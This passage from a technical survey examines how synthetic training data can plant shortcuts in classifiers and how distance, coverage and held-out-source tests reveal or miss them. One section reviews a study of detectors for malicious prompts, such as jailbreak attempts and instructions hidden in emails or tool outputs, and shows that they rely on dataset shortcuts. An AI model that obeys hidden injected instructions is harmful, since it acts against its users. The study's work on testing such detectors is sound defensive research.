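| BicycleGAN | BicycleGAN | 99% | 69% | 83% |
| Palette | Palette | 88% | 73% | 81% |

Either the 76% for Palette or the class rates beside it must be wrong, since the class rates average 69%. Either way, a training set with one real class gave worse results than an entirely synthetic one. Almost all the errors were in one direction. When only the void scans in training were real, the classifier classified most real test scans as void, and with full-size BicycleGAN images it classified all of them as void. It had evidently learned to separate real from synthetic images rather than detect the grid.

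To make the traces visible, Wimmer and colleagues converted 5,000 synthetic and 5,000 real scans into frequency spectra, which show how strongly patterns of each spacing occur in an image. They then subtracted one group's average spectrum from the other's. BicycleGAN left a regular grid of peaks, and Palette left fainter repeating patterns. The patterns also differed between the two classes, so a classifier trained entirely on synthetic scans could still have used those differences as a shortcut. That may be one reason those classifiers scored 8 to 10 points below the one trained on real scans, although Palette's void scans also lacked variety.

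The researchers then tried to remove the fingerprints with two methods from work on evading deepfake detectors. The first subtracts the average difference between the synthetic and real spectra from every synthetic image. The second removes the peaks in the spectra, but it also changed the images' colours and brightness. Neither removed much of the fingerprint. With both classes synthetic, balanced accuracy for BicycleGAN fell from 83% to 81% with the first method and 57% with the second. For Palette, it fell from 81% to 65% and 56%, respectively.

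With BicycleGAN images in the authentic class only, balanced accuracy rose from 56% to 62% when the average was subtracted, which contradicts the paper's statement that both methods made the results worse. The corresponding figures for Palette match BicycleGAN's in every digit, which suggests a copying error.

### Agreement between feature-importance rankings

The weakest test of reliance compares which features matter most to the classifier trained on real data and to the one trained on augmented data. For tables, *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) ranks the features by Shapley values and compares the rankings using normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. Let gᵢ be the importance, in the real-data classifier, of the feature that the other classifier ranks in position i. The score is

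nDCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), divided by the highest value that any order could give.

Identical rankings have an nDCG of 1, but very different ones can also score high. If four features have importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the other classifier ranks them in the opposite order, nDCG is still 0.75.

*Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) describes the same comparison with rank-biased overlap:

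RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ A_d,

where A_d is the share of the top d features that the two lists have in common, and p, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight goes to positions further down.

Small changes in training can shift the feature rankings, according to the medical study, so the developer should retrain the real-data classifier with other random seeds and measure how well the rankings agree. If they agree at 0.85, a score of 0.84 between real and augmented training is no sign that augmentation changed the rankings.

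Correlated features make feature importance rankings unstable even when the predictions stay the same. If "kindly" and "conduct" always occur together, a classifier can put all its weight on "kindly", all of it on "conduct" or half on each. The importance of each word differs across these three cases, although the classifier's output is the same.

High agreement doesn't show that the features are the right ones either, because the classifier trained on real data may rely on shortcuts. Low agreement can be a good sign if augmentation has stopped the new classifier from relying on one of them. *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data* (2020) compared two traffic-sign classifiers by highlighting the parts of each picture that influenced them. The highlights were diffuse for the classifier trained on real photographs and more focused on meaningful parts of the sign for the one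 trained only on synthetic images.

For text, attribution methods highlight the words that contributed to a decision, but they can miss a shortcut or highlight one that the classifier does not use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models that verifiably relied on planted artefacts. The explanations they tested were ineffective when the user did not know the artefact in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes indicated reliance on an artefact in models that did not use it.

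*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) assesses some methods more favorably. It compares explanations from a model that has learned a shortcut with those from a model that has not, which is similar to comparing a model trained on augmented data with one trained on real data. The settings also matter. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) planted shortcuts in text datasets and found that configurations other researchers had dismissed could be better at revealing the shortcuts.

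A developer can run the same kind of trial before trusting an attribution method. The developer adds a rare word to 90% of the harmful training examples, retrains the classifier and checks that the method ranks the word near the top. In a control run, the developer adds the word to both classes equally often, and the method should no longer rank it highly. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) points out that planted shortcuts are often extreme, so the trial should include weaker ones too.

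### Removing or swapping a feature

Changing a feature in the input and measuring the change in the classifier's output gives more direct evidence. If f(x) is the classifier's score for a real text x and x′ is the same text with the feature added, the effect is the average of

f(x′) − f(x).

The developer calculates the effect for both classifiers on the same texts. In an invented example, adding a stock phrase to 500 harmless posts raises the average score by 0.02 for the classifier trained on real data and by 0.35 for the one trained on augmented data. If a phrase that is equally long and unusual but not an artefact raises the second classifier's score by only 0.03, most of the 0.35 is due to the stock phrase itself.

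Adding the phrase is more informative here than deleting it, because only 2% of real posts contain it. Deletion works better for features that are common in real data, such as slurs, but the developer has to check whether the deletion changes the correct label.

An edit can also make a text or picture unnatural, and the classifier may react to that. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) controls for this with a dataset in which researchers cut the main object out of a photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In one version the background comes from another picture of the same class, and in the other it comes from a picture of a different class. Both versions contain the same signs of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures reliance on the background. All the models relied very little on backgrounds, and those trained on synthetic images did so about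 as much as a strong model trained on real images. However, this test would not detect reliance on a generator's fingerprint.

This test can also miss features the classifier relies on when those features are correlated. Suppose a classifier flags any post that contains "kindly" or "conduct". In a post that contains both, deleting only one word doesn't change the prediction, so the classifier appears to rely on neither. The developer would have to delete both at once, which requires knowing which words to test together.

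### Matched pairs and functional tests

Matched pairs test whether the classifier responds to the core feature when everything else stays the same. One post might say that immigrants should be attacked and the other that they should be protected. A good classifier labels the two posts differently. Other pairs differ only in something irrelevant, such as a full stop, and both posts should get the same label.

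The developer should count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. If neither post contains the stock phrase, a classifier that relies only on the phrase labels both "harmless", so it gets half of the posts right but none of the pairs. Random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right.

Each original post and its paraphrase form another kind of pair. If annotators confirm that both deserve the same label, a consistent difference between the classifier's scores for the two shows that it is reacting to writing style. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) does something similar for images. It describes a scene by its contents and surroundings, generates a synthetic picture from the description, finds a real picture that fits the same description, and compares the features that drive a system's decision on each. This comparison is possible only for scenes that occur in the real collection.

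Functional tests extend the idea to a suite of examples, each testing a particular ability, as HateCheck does for hate speech. They can reveal a weakness that an average score hides, but only if the test's creators thought of it. Sentences from templates may also be so unlike real posts that a classifier that passes the suite still fails in use.

### Holding out a generator or dataset

A developer who does not know which artefact to look for can hold out all the data from one source. If a classifier relies on traces of that source, it should do worse when the source is missing from its training data.

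*RoSE* (2025) applies this to LLM-written data when no human-written test set is available. Several LLMs each write training and test examples for the same task. For each LLM, *RoSE* trains a small classifier on that LLM's examples and tests it on the examples from all the others. It repeats this ten times and chooses the LLM whose classifier has the highest average score. A developer can also compare a classifier's average with its score on new examples from the LLM that wrote its training data. If the average is much lower, this suggests that the classifier relies on something peculiar to that LLM.

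A test that uses only synthetic held-out sources would miss artefacts that all the LLMs share. Odunlami and colleagues built a worst-case classifier that did well on images from four generators but failed on real images, so at least one of the held-out sources should be real.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested this approach on text classifiers that detect malicious prompts. These include requests for harmful information, attempts to talk an LLM out of its safety rules, and instructions hidden in material the LLM will process, such as an email. The data consist of about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which Fomin merged for the main tests, leaving 17. Six of the 17 contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so any feature that identifies one of these 11 datasets also predicts the label. The sources here are datasets rather than generators, but the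 confounding has the same structure.

The main classifier is a logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message. With five-fold cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and test data, its AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then trained it on all datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC over all the held-out predictions fell to 0.912. For three other LLMs from two other families, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

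Six datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy by source:

| Dataset | Malicious prompts | Accuracy when the dataset is in training | Accuracy when it is held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

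The two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset, so small gaps mean little. The large gap for jayavibhav shows that a dataset can be confounded even if it contains both classes.

Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. A held-out dataset can contain a kind of attack the classifier has never seen, which would hurt its performance even if it used only core features. Pooling may also exaggerate the drop in AUROC, because the scores come from a different classifier for each dataset and may not be on the same scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. But AUROC within a single dataset was sometimes low too, going down to 0.655.

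To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin trained a version of the classifier on sparse autoencoder features and measured how much of each feature's weight survived when a dataset was missing. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full classifier and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset i, its retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ.

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 when one dataset is removed has a retention of 0.15, so most of its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, and found 14 among the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama and 22 among the 50 for Gemma 3 27B. The count depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it would be 7 at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were also much more common in malicious prompts than in benign ones, so comparing frequencies by class would have made them look like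 good features.

Removing all 14 features changed AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin suggests that other features compensated and does not claim that the 14 caused the gap. This is the same problem as with the two interchangeable words, but on a larger scale. A classifier can have many ways to recognise a source, so blocking a few of them makes little difference.

Seven attempts to close the gap also failed, changing accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so some of the information that identifies a dataset seems to also help detect attacks. The effect varied widely across datasets, with accuracy rising by 21 points on one dataset of malicious emails and falling by 34 on a dataset of instructions hidden in tool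 outputs.

Holding out one dataset can understate the problem if a similar one remains in training. Fomin's collection has two sets of plainly harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. Accuracy on them was 71.1% when each was held out separately and 44.6% when both were held out together. The same could happen with synthetic data if a developer holds out one LLM's output but trains on output from another in the same family, or uses the same prompts with every LLM.

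## What distance and coverage measures show, and what they miss

A developer must train a new classifier for each source held out. Distance and coverage measures take less work because the developer can calculate them before training a classifier. A distance summarises how far the synthetic inputs are from the real ones, and coverage is the share of the real data with synthetic examples nearby.

Distance and coverage measures start from an embedding, a function that turns each text or image into a vector so that similar examples lie close together. The function is usually a neural network trained for another purpose.

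### Distances between datasets

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance used in the patent study, compares average similarities. It needs a kernel k(a, b), a function that gives the similarity of two examples. A common choice is exp(−‖a − b‖²/2h²), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. If x and x′ are random real examples and s and s′ random synthetic ones, then

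MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2E[k(x, s)].

A simpler kernel could equal 1 if two posts attack the same group and 0 otherwise. In this example, half of the real posts attack women and half attack immigrants, while the synthetic posts are split 90 to 10. Two real posts match with probability 0.50, two synthetic posts with probability 0.82, and a real and a synthetic post with probability 0.50. MMD² is therefore 0.50 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. It would be zero if the real and synthetic posts had the same split.

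With the exponential kernel, MMD depends on the width h. If h is very small, hardly any two examples count as similar. If h is very large, MMD measures little more than the difference between the two averages.

The Fréchet distance describes each dataset by its mean vector μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how the dimensions vary, separately and together:

d² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½),

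where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension this reduces to (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)², where σ is the standard deviation. The Fréchet Inception Distance, long the most popular score for image generators, applies the formula to embeddings from an image classifier.

Two very different datasets can have a Fréchet distance of zero, because the formula uses only means and covariances. Suppose half of the real posts lie at −1 and half at +1, and the synthetic posts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The distance is zero, although 38% of the synthetic posts lie between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are no real posts.

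A single distance also doesn't distinguish unrealistic examples from missing ones. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) cites image generators with similar Fréchet distances whose pictures differed in realism and variety. The paper proposes measuring realism with density and variety with coverage.

### Density and coverage for six posts

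Both measures draw a sphere around each real example. Its radius is the distance to the kth nearest other real example. With N real and M synthetic examples,

coverage = (number of spheres that contain at least one synthetic example) / N

density = (number of synthetic examples in each sphere, added up over all spheres) / (kM).

Coverage lies between 0 and 1. Density can exceed 1, and its expected value is exactly 1 if both datasets come from the same distribution.

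Suppose an embedding places six real posts on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10, and k is 1. Synthetic set A has posts at 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9. Set B is the same except that its last post is at 7.

| Real post | Its sphere | Posts from set A inside | Posts from set B inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 to 9 | 0 | 1 |
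| 10 | 6 to 14 | 0 | 1 |

Set A has a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, and a density of 12/6, or 2. High density with low coverage indicates that the synthetic posts cluster around a small part of the real data.

In set B, moving one synthetic post doubles coverage to 0.67 and leaves density at 2. The Fréchet distance (d²) also falls, from 14.4 to 3.4. Yet five of the six synthetic posts are still crowded together. Coverage counts only whether each real post's sphere contains a synthetic post, and isolated real posts have large spheres that a synthetic post can easily fall inside.

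Even a perfect generator does not reach a coverage of 1. Naeem and colleagues derive its expected value as

1 − [(N − 1)…(N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)…(M + N − k)].

For six real posts, six synthetic posts and k = 1, a perfect generator's expected coverage is 1 − 5/11, or 0.55. Set B scores higher than that. With 60 synthetic posts, the expected coverage would be 0.92, so a developer comparing two generators should take the same number of examples from each. Naeem and colleagues recommend 10,000 real and 10,000 synthetic examples with k = 5, which gives an expected coverage of 0.97.

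Precision and recall, an older pair of measures, are easier to distort. Recall counts the real examples that fall inside spheres drawn around the synthetic ones. If a generator produces scattered, unrealistic examples, the spheres are large and may contain many real examples that resemble none of its output.

### Typical examples and copies

Density and coverage do not directly show whether synthetic examples are too typical. Alaa and colleagues (2022) addressed this with α-precision, P_α, which is the share of the synthetic data that falls in the smallest region containing a share α of the real data. If the two distributions match, P_α equals α for every α. If 95% of the synthetic posts fall in the region that holds the most typical half of the real ones, the synthetic posts are too typical as a group, even though each one may look realistic.

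A single score summarises the whole curve:

1 − 2∫₀¹ |P_α − α| dα.

The score is 1 for a perfect match. It is 0 if every synthetic post sits at the exact centre of the real data, because P_α is then 1 for every α above zero and the integral is ½. It is also 0 if no synthetic post lies in any of the regions.

β-recall swaps the roles. It is the share of real examples in the smallest region that contains a share β of the synthetic ones. A low value means that the synthetic data concentrate where few real examples are.

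A generator that repeats its training examples would do very well on all of these measures. Alaa and colleagues therefore added authenticity, an estimate of the share of synthetic examples that are not near-copies of training data. Their test counts a synthetic example as a copy if it is closer to its nearest training example than any other training example is. By this rule, all six posts in set A and all six in set B are copies, although none is identical to a real post. The test is crude when the real data are this sparse.

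### What the embedding leaves out

"Near" means near in the embedding. Comparing images pixel by pixel would be misleading, because shifting a picture by one pixel can change its pixel values a lot even though it looks the same to a person. Image researchers usually take an embedding from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Naeem and colleagues found that such embeddings give odd results for images unlike ordinary photographs. For handwritten digits and pictures of sound frequencies, a network with random weights gave more sensible results.

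The choice can reverse a comparison. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, studied two synthetic versions of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the first, CIFAKE, and a generator called EDM produced the second. Classifiers trained on the EDM images did nearly as well on real photographs as classifiers trained on real ones, while the Stable Diffusion images were much less useful.

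The researchers measured the distance between the centres of the real and synthetic images in each class. In DINOv2 and DINOv3, two embeddings learned from images alone, the EDM images were closer to the real ones than the Stable Diffusion images were in all ten classes. In CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, the less useful Stable Diffusion images were closer in eight of the ten.

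| Class | CLIP: Stable Diffusion / EDM | DINOv3: Stable Diffusion / EDM |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1.35 / 2.26 | 1.93 / 0.35 |
| Truck | 1.21 / 1.82 | 0.89 / 0.52 |
| Frog | 5.15 / 1.89 | 3.60 / 0.38 |

Paxton and colleagues suggest that CLIP emphasises what a picture shows, while DINO captures more of its shapes and textures. Their distances are rough because they first reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP or t-SNE, which aim to keep neighbours together but can distort the distances between groups. The CLIP distances still favoured the Stable Diffusion images in eight classes with both methods.

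The same problem can affect text. An embedding that groups posts by topic may place a softened paraphrase next to the hateful original. Coverage would then be high even if, as in the hate speech study, many paraphrases no longer matched their label. None of these measures uses labels, so swapping every "hateful" and "not hateful" label in the synthetic data would not change the values for the whole dataset. Calculating them separately for each class would reveal the swap, but only if the embedding separates hateful posts from harmless ones.

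### Swapping training and test data

Swap tests bring the labels in, by training a classifier on one kind of data and testing it on another.

| Test | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-to-real | Synthetic | Real |
| Real-to-synthetic | Real | Synthetic |
| Augmented-to-real | Real and synthetic | Real |

Comparing the augmented-to-real score with the score after training on real data alone directly measures how useful augmentation is. The synthetic-to-real score measures how well synthetic data replaces real data, which can lead to a different conclusion, as it did for the hate speech paraphrases on posts from the same source.

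A high real-to-synthetic score and a low synthetic-to-real score suggest that the synthetic examples are individually recognisable but leave out much of the real data. Suppose hateful posts take four equally common forms, and an LLM writes only one of them. A classifier trained on real posts recognises 90% of each form, so its recall on the synthetic posts is 90%. A classifier trained on the synthetic posts recognises 90% of the form it has seen and 10% of each of the other three, so its recall on real posts is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10%, or 30%. The same gap can appear if the synthetic examples contain an artefact that predicts the label.

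The opposite gap, a low real-to-synthetic score, is harder to interpret. It may mean that the synthetic labels are wrong, or that the classifier trained on real posts relies on a shortcut, such as slurs, that the synthetic posts lack. Annotators could help distinguish the two by relabeling the posts on which the classifier and the synthetic labels disagree.

Filtering can make the real-to-synthetic score meaningless. If the developer has discarded every synthetic post that the real-data classifier would label differently, that classifier will score 100% on the rest.

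### Better-looking images, worse classifiers

Lampis, Lomurno and Matteucci, in *Bridging the Gap* (2023), trace the synthetic-to-real test for image generators to Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), who called the result the Classification Accuracy Score. If a generator had captured the real distribution, its images should train a classifier about as well as real ones. In practice, classifiers trained on synthetic images were less accurate, even when the images looked excellent and were almost unlimited in number.

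Lampis and colleagues reduced the gap to between 1.8 and 4.0 points on five datasets of small images. One of their techniques gives the generator more widely spread random inputs than it received in training. This lowers the average quality of the images but makes the collection more varied.

Newer generators have not closed the gap by themselves. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* tested thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet categories, prompted only with the category's name. The researchers then trained the same kind of classifier on each model's 100,000 images. The table shows some of the results.

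| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Classifiers tended to be less accurate on real photographs when their training images came from newer generators, or from those that followed prompts more closely. The decline was not steady, since SDXL-Turbo, a fast generator from 2023, led to an accuracy of only 10.3%. Across all thirteen generators, higher accuracy on synthetic images tended to go with lower accuracy on real ones, and the published figures give a correlation of about −0.45.

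The swap tests showed the gap expected from narrow data. Classifiers trained on real photographs recognised the synthetic images comparatively well, but classifiers trained on synthetic images did poorly on real photographs. The density and coverage results were also consistent with narrow data. Higher coverage generally went with higher accuracy, while many of the least useful sets had high density and low coverage. A developer who used density as a measure of quality would often have chosen a worse generator. Some sets, such as those from SDXL and Sana, were low on both measures, which suggests that their images lay outside the distribution of real images.

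In another version of the experiment, GPT-4.1 nano described each real training photograph, and the generators used the descriptions as prompts. Accuracy rose, especially for generators that had done badly with category names. It is less clear that better coverage caused the gain, because the paper is inconsistent about how coverage and density changed. According to the results section, coverage rose and density fell. According to the discussion, both improved, and according to the introduction, density rose and coverage fell. The method is also a best case, since it requires the real photographs that synthetic data are supposed to replace.

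An embedding may also miss the loss of fine detail. The researchers passed real photographs through the part of three generators that compresses and rebuilds images, then trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy on untouched photographs fell only from 73.0% to about 70%. When they removed everything but fine detail from both the training and test images, accuracy fell from 51.6% to about 37%. The rebuilt photographs showed the same scenes, so an embedding that mainly reflects a picture's content would probably change little. The study used CLIP to calculate density and coverage.

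These results apply only to replacing real data with synthetic data. The study did not test adding synthetic data to varied real data, where a narrow synthetic set could still help.

### Distance and accuracy in CIFAKE

In the CIFAKE experiment, classes whose synthetic images were further from the real ones tended to have lower F1 scores. Frogs were among the furthest. On real photographs of frogs, MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, had an F1 of 0.12 after training on the Stable Diffusion images and 0.86 after training on real ones. The link between distance and F1 was weaker for the EDM images, which were close to the real photographs in every class.

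Paxton and colleagues also calculated the entropy of each class's brightness values, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Across three classifiers and three ways of measuring brightness, the difference in entropy between the Stable Diffusion and real images had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.87 with the loss in F1. The difference in mean brightness had no such link. But each correlation is based on only ten classes, and the paper reports 135 correlations, so some would be high by chance. The nine between entropy difference and F1 loss are all positive, but they use the same ten classes and so are not independent evidence.

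One of their experiments shows why reducing the distance is not always enough. They replaced the synthetic frogs with real photographs and kept the other nine classes synthetic. This brought the training set closer to the real data, but the average F1 across classes fell by 0.03 to 0.07, depending on the classifier. Recall for frogs rose by 0.66 to 0.92, while precision fell by 0.42 to 0.69. The classifiers were evidently labelling many other real photographs as frogs. Paxton and colleagues attribute the result to a disturbed balance between the classes. A more specific explanation is source-label confounding, since "real" had become a reliable sign of "frog" in the training set, as it had of "void" for the holographic labels.

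Mixing real photographs into all ten classes avoided this problem. When 30 to 40% of the images in each class were real, the classifiers did about as well as with real images alone. Paxton and colleagues conclude that such a mixture makes the synthetic images safe to use. They don't report a score for training on that 30 to 40% without the synthetic images, so it is unclear how much the synthetic images contributed.

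These results do not support a fixed rule for predicting accuracy from distance, and neither does the patent study, where the correlation between distance and gain changed sign as the real dataset grew.

### Tests with known answers

Some of the inconsistency may come from the measures themselves. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of realism and variety measures, including density with coverage and α-precision with β-recall, on artificial data for which they could work out how a good measure should behave.

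In one test, the real and synthetic data fill two boxes that overlap by 20%, so the measures should be close to 0.2. In another, the real data lie on the surface of one sphere and the synthetic data on the surface of a larger or smaller one. The surfaces never overlap, so every measure should be near zero. Earlier work had found that, in high dimensions, many measures are correct when the synthetic sphere is larger or when it is smaller, but not both. Further tests add an outlier, drop clusters from the synthetic data, change the units of one variable, or round continuous values to whole numbers.

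Every measure failed many of these tests. Räisä and colleagues report that the measures often did not capture even the basic properties they were supposed to measure.

One test uses two datasets that have different values in one dimension and identical distributions in many others. Real and synthetic posts could easily fit this pattern if they differ only in hostility. Suppose an embedding has 100 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them measures hostility. The synthetic posts average three standard deviations lower on that dimension. A detector that used only hostility could tell real from synthetic posts with a balanced accuracy of 93%. But the typical distance between two posts is 14.1 (√200) if both are real and 14.5 (√209) if one is synthetic. A measure based on overall distance will therefore understate the difference, because most of the distance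 comes from the other 99 dimensions.

A measure that fails a test can still be useful. Many of the criteria require values close to 0 or 1 in extreme cases, and a measure can miss those values but still rank generators correctly. Räisä and colleagues defend the stricter standard by arguing that even the best of several synthetic datasets may be poor, which a ranking would not reveal. They also point out that a real dataset can combine several of the problems they tested one at a time.

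Räisä and colleagues' requirements for a good measure include that the quantity it stands in for be impractical to calculate. A developer who has real test data and the resources to train the classifier should therefore measure its accuracy directly. Distances can then help explain a poor result or narrow down a long list of generators. Räisä and colleagues also ask only that a measure be stable with 1,000 or more real examples, so a measure that met their standard could still be unreliable with a few hundred.

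### What synthetic data cannot rule out

Better measures would solve only part of the problem. Odunlami and colleagues ask when low error on synthetic data guarantees low error on real data, assuming the same rule determines the correct labels in both. The answer depends on how much of the real data the generator covers.

- **All of it.** The generator can produce every kind of real input. If no kind of input is more than C times as common in the real data as in the synthetic data, a classifier's excess error (its error beyond that of the best possible classifier) is at most C times as high on the real data. With C = 10 and an excess error of 0.5% on synthetic data, the excess error on real data is at most 5%.
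- **Part of it.** A guarantee is possible for the covered part, but the classifier may do anything on the rest.
- **None of it.** Without further assumptions, there is no guarantee at all.

"Covered" has a stricter meaning here than in the coverage measure. A generated photograph can lie very close to a real one in an embedding but contain a faint pattern that no real photograph has. If every generated photograph contains such a pattern, coverage may be close to 1 even though the generator cannot produce any real photograph. The Wasserstein distance, the average distance that one dataset's examples would have to move to match the other's, can also be arbitrarily small when the two distributions do not overlap.

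No score calculated from synthetic data can show how a classifier handles the kinds of real posts that the LLM never writes. Suppose an LLM writes only in formal English, while half of the real posts contain slang. Classifier A labels every post correctly. Classifier B gives the same answers as A for formal posts and the opposite answers for posts with slang. The two agree on every post the LLM could write, so they have the same accuracy, AUROC and calibration on any synthetic test set, however large. But B mislabels half of the real posts. Which classifier the developer gets depends on the classifier's design, its starting weights and the training method.

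### How smoothness restores a guarantee

Classifier B has to reverse its answers abruptly when a post changes from formal English to slang. Odunlami and colleagues rule out such classifiers with a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast a function can change. Let f(x) be the classifier's log-odds for the positive class, so that its decision changes where f crosses zero. The condition is

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

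where L is the highest permitted rate of change. If f is 2 at some synthetic example and L is 4, f cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.5, and the classifier must give the same answer everywhere in that range.

The correct labels must also change gradually. Let f* be the true log-odds and L* its limit. Around each synthetic example that the classifier gets right, both the classifier's answer and the correct answer stay the same within a radius of

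r = min(|f|/L, |f*|/L*).

If f* is 3 and L* is 10 at the same example, the second term is 0.3, so r is 0.3. The classifier is therefore right about every real input within 0.3 of this example, or at least as right as the best possible classifier. Drawing such a sphere around every correctly classified synthetic example gives the bound

excess error on real data ≤ share of real inputs outside all the spheres.

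If 92% of real inputs lie inside at least one sphere, the classifier's error is at most 8 percentage points above the lowest possible error. This holds even if the generator cannot exactly reproduce any real input.

The bound resembles coverage, but its spheres surround the synthetic examples, and their size depends on the classifier and the task. A developer could in principle use unlabeled real inputs to estimate the share that falls outside the spheres, but nobody knows L* for a task such as hate speech detection, and it may be very large. For example, changing "attacked" to "protected" can reverse the label of a post about immigrants. If an embedding places the two versions close together, the correct label changes sharply over a short distance and the spheres become tiny. Making the classifier smoother does not solve this problem, and a classifier that is too smooth cannot fit the correct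 rule.

### The worst case and ordinary training

Odunlami and colleagues tested how bad the worst case can get, using real photographs of big cats and bears. They had a model describe each of 10,400 ImageNet photographs and gave the descriptions to four recent image generators to produce synthetic images. They then trained a classifier on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. It erred on at most 0.5% of synthetic images and 99.25% of real ones.

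If the generators had covered the real photographs, the two sets of labels would have conflicted and no classifier could have learned both. The result therefore suggests that real and generated images hardly overlap, and so does the nearly perfect accuracy of a detector trained to tell them apart. The result gives little indication of how often a developer would get such a classifier by accident. Odunlami and colleagues expect this would almost never happen, because nobody would normally train on reversed labels.

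Under ordinary training, Odunlami and colleagues found a more encouraging correlation between synthetic and real error across 90 networks of 14 types, all trained only on synthetic images. The correlation held for every generator, and for Qwen-Image, synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in real error. If synthetic and real images barely overlap, the training data alone cannot explain this. Odunlami and colleagues attribute it to the networks' inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to learn some rules rather than others.

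The correlation applies to networks trained on images from the same generator. It can reverse across generators, as it did for the thirteen models, where it was −0.45. Qwen-Image had the strongest correlation in one study but produced the least useful training data in the other, although the prompts differed. Accuracy on synthetic images may therefore help a developer choose between classifiers, but it is a poor way to choose between generators. Even when the correlation is high, it does not establish how large the error on real images is, since all the networks could perform much worse on real images than on synthetic ones.

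Ordinary training also gave erratic results in a simpler experiment with points in a plane. The researchers gradually shifted the synthetic points away from the real ones, across the boundary between the classes, and trained many networks at each step. At one intermediate distance, the best networks still had the lowest possible error and the worst did no better than guessing, although all were trained by the same method on data from the same distributions.

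The theory assumes that the synthetic labels are as correct as the real ones. Many of the hate speech paraphrases would violate this assumption. If the generator's softened posts are labeled "hateful" along with the hostile ones, a classifier can fit the synthetic data perfectly and still make mistakes on mild real posts. Better coverage of the real inputs may then cause more mistakes, because the wrong labels affect more of those inputs.

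## Grounding, filtering and mixing in real data

When synthetic data differ from real data, a developer can try three main fixes: putting real examples in the prompt (grounding), filtering out unsuitable texts, or mixing in real data to offset the remaining flaws. Each can make the data more faithful without making the classifier more accurate, and sometimes accuracy rises without the data becoming more faithful.

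### A 2023 test on sarcasm

Veselovsky and colleagues compared several corrections, using ChatGPT to write training data for a sarcasm classifier. Three of the researchers first read hundreds of real and generated texts. The generated ones covered few topics, expressed sarcasm in few ways and had a recognisable style. The researchers then generated data by four methods:

- **Simple prompts** asked 500 times for ten random sarcastic and non-sarcastic texts.
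- **Grounded prompts** included a real tweet. ChatGPT either wrote similar texts or rewrote the tweet, in both cases producing sarcastic and non-sarcastic versions.
- **Taxonomy prompts** first had ChatGPT list different ways of being sarcastic, then had it rewrite a real tweet in one of those ways.
- **Filtering** used a real-versus-synthetic detector to discard the grounded texts that looked most synthetic.

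They trained the same small classifier on each synthetic dataset alone and tested it on real tweets. The last column of the table gives the share of training texts that a detector classified as real.

| Training data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Passing as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompts | 0.71 | 0.48 | 4% |
| Grounded, similar texts | 0.67 | 0.55 | 13% |
| Grounded, rewritten tweets | 0.70 | 0.55 | 15% |
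| Grounded, with taxonomy | 0.67 | 0.51 | 20% |
| Grounded, then filtered | 0.27 | 0.26 | 56% |
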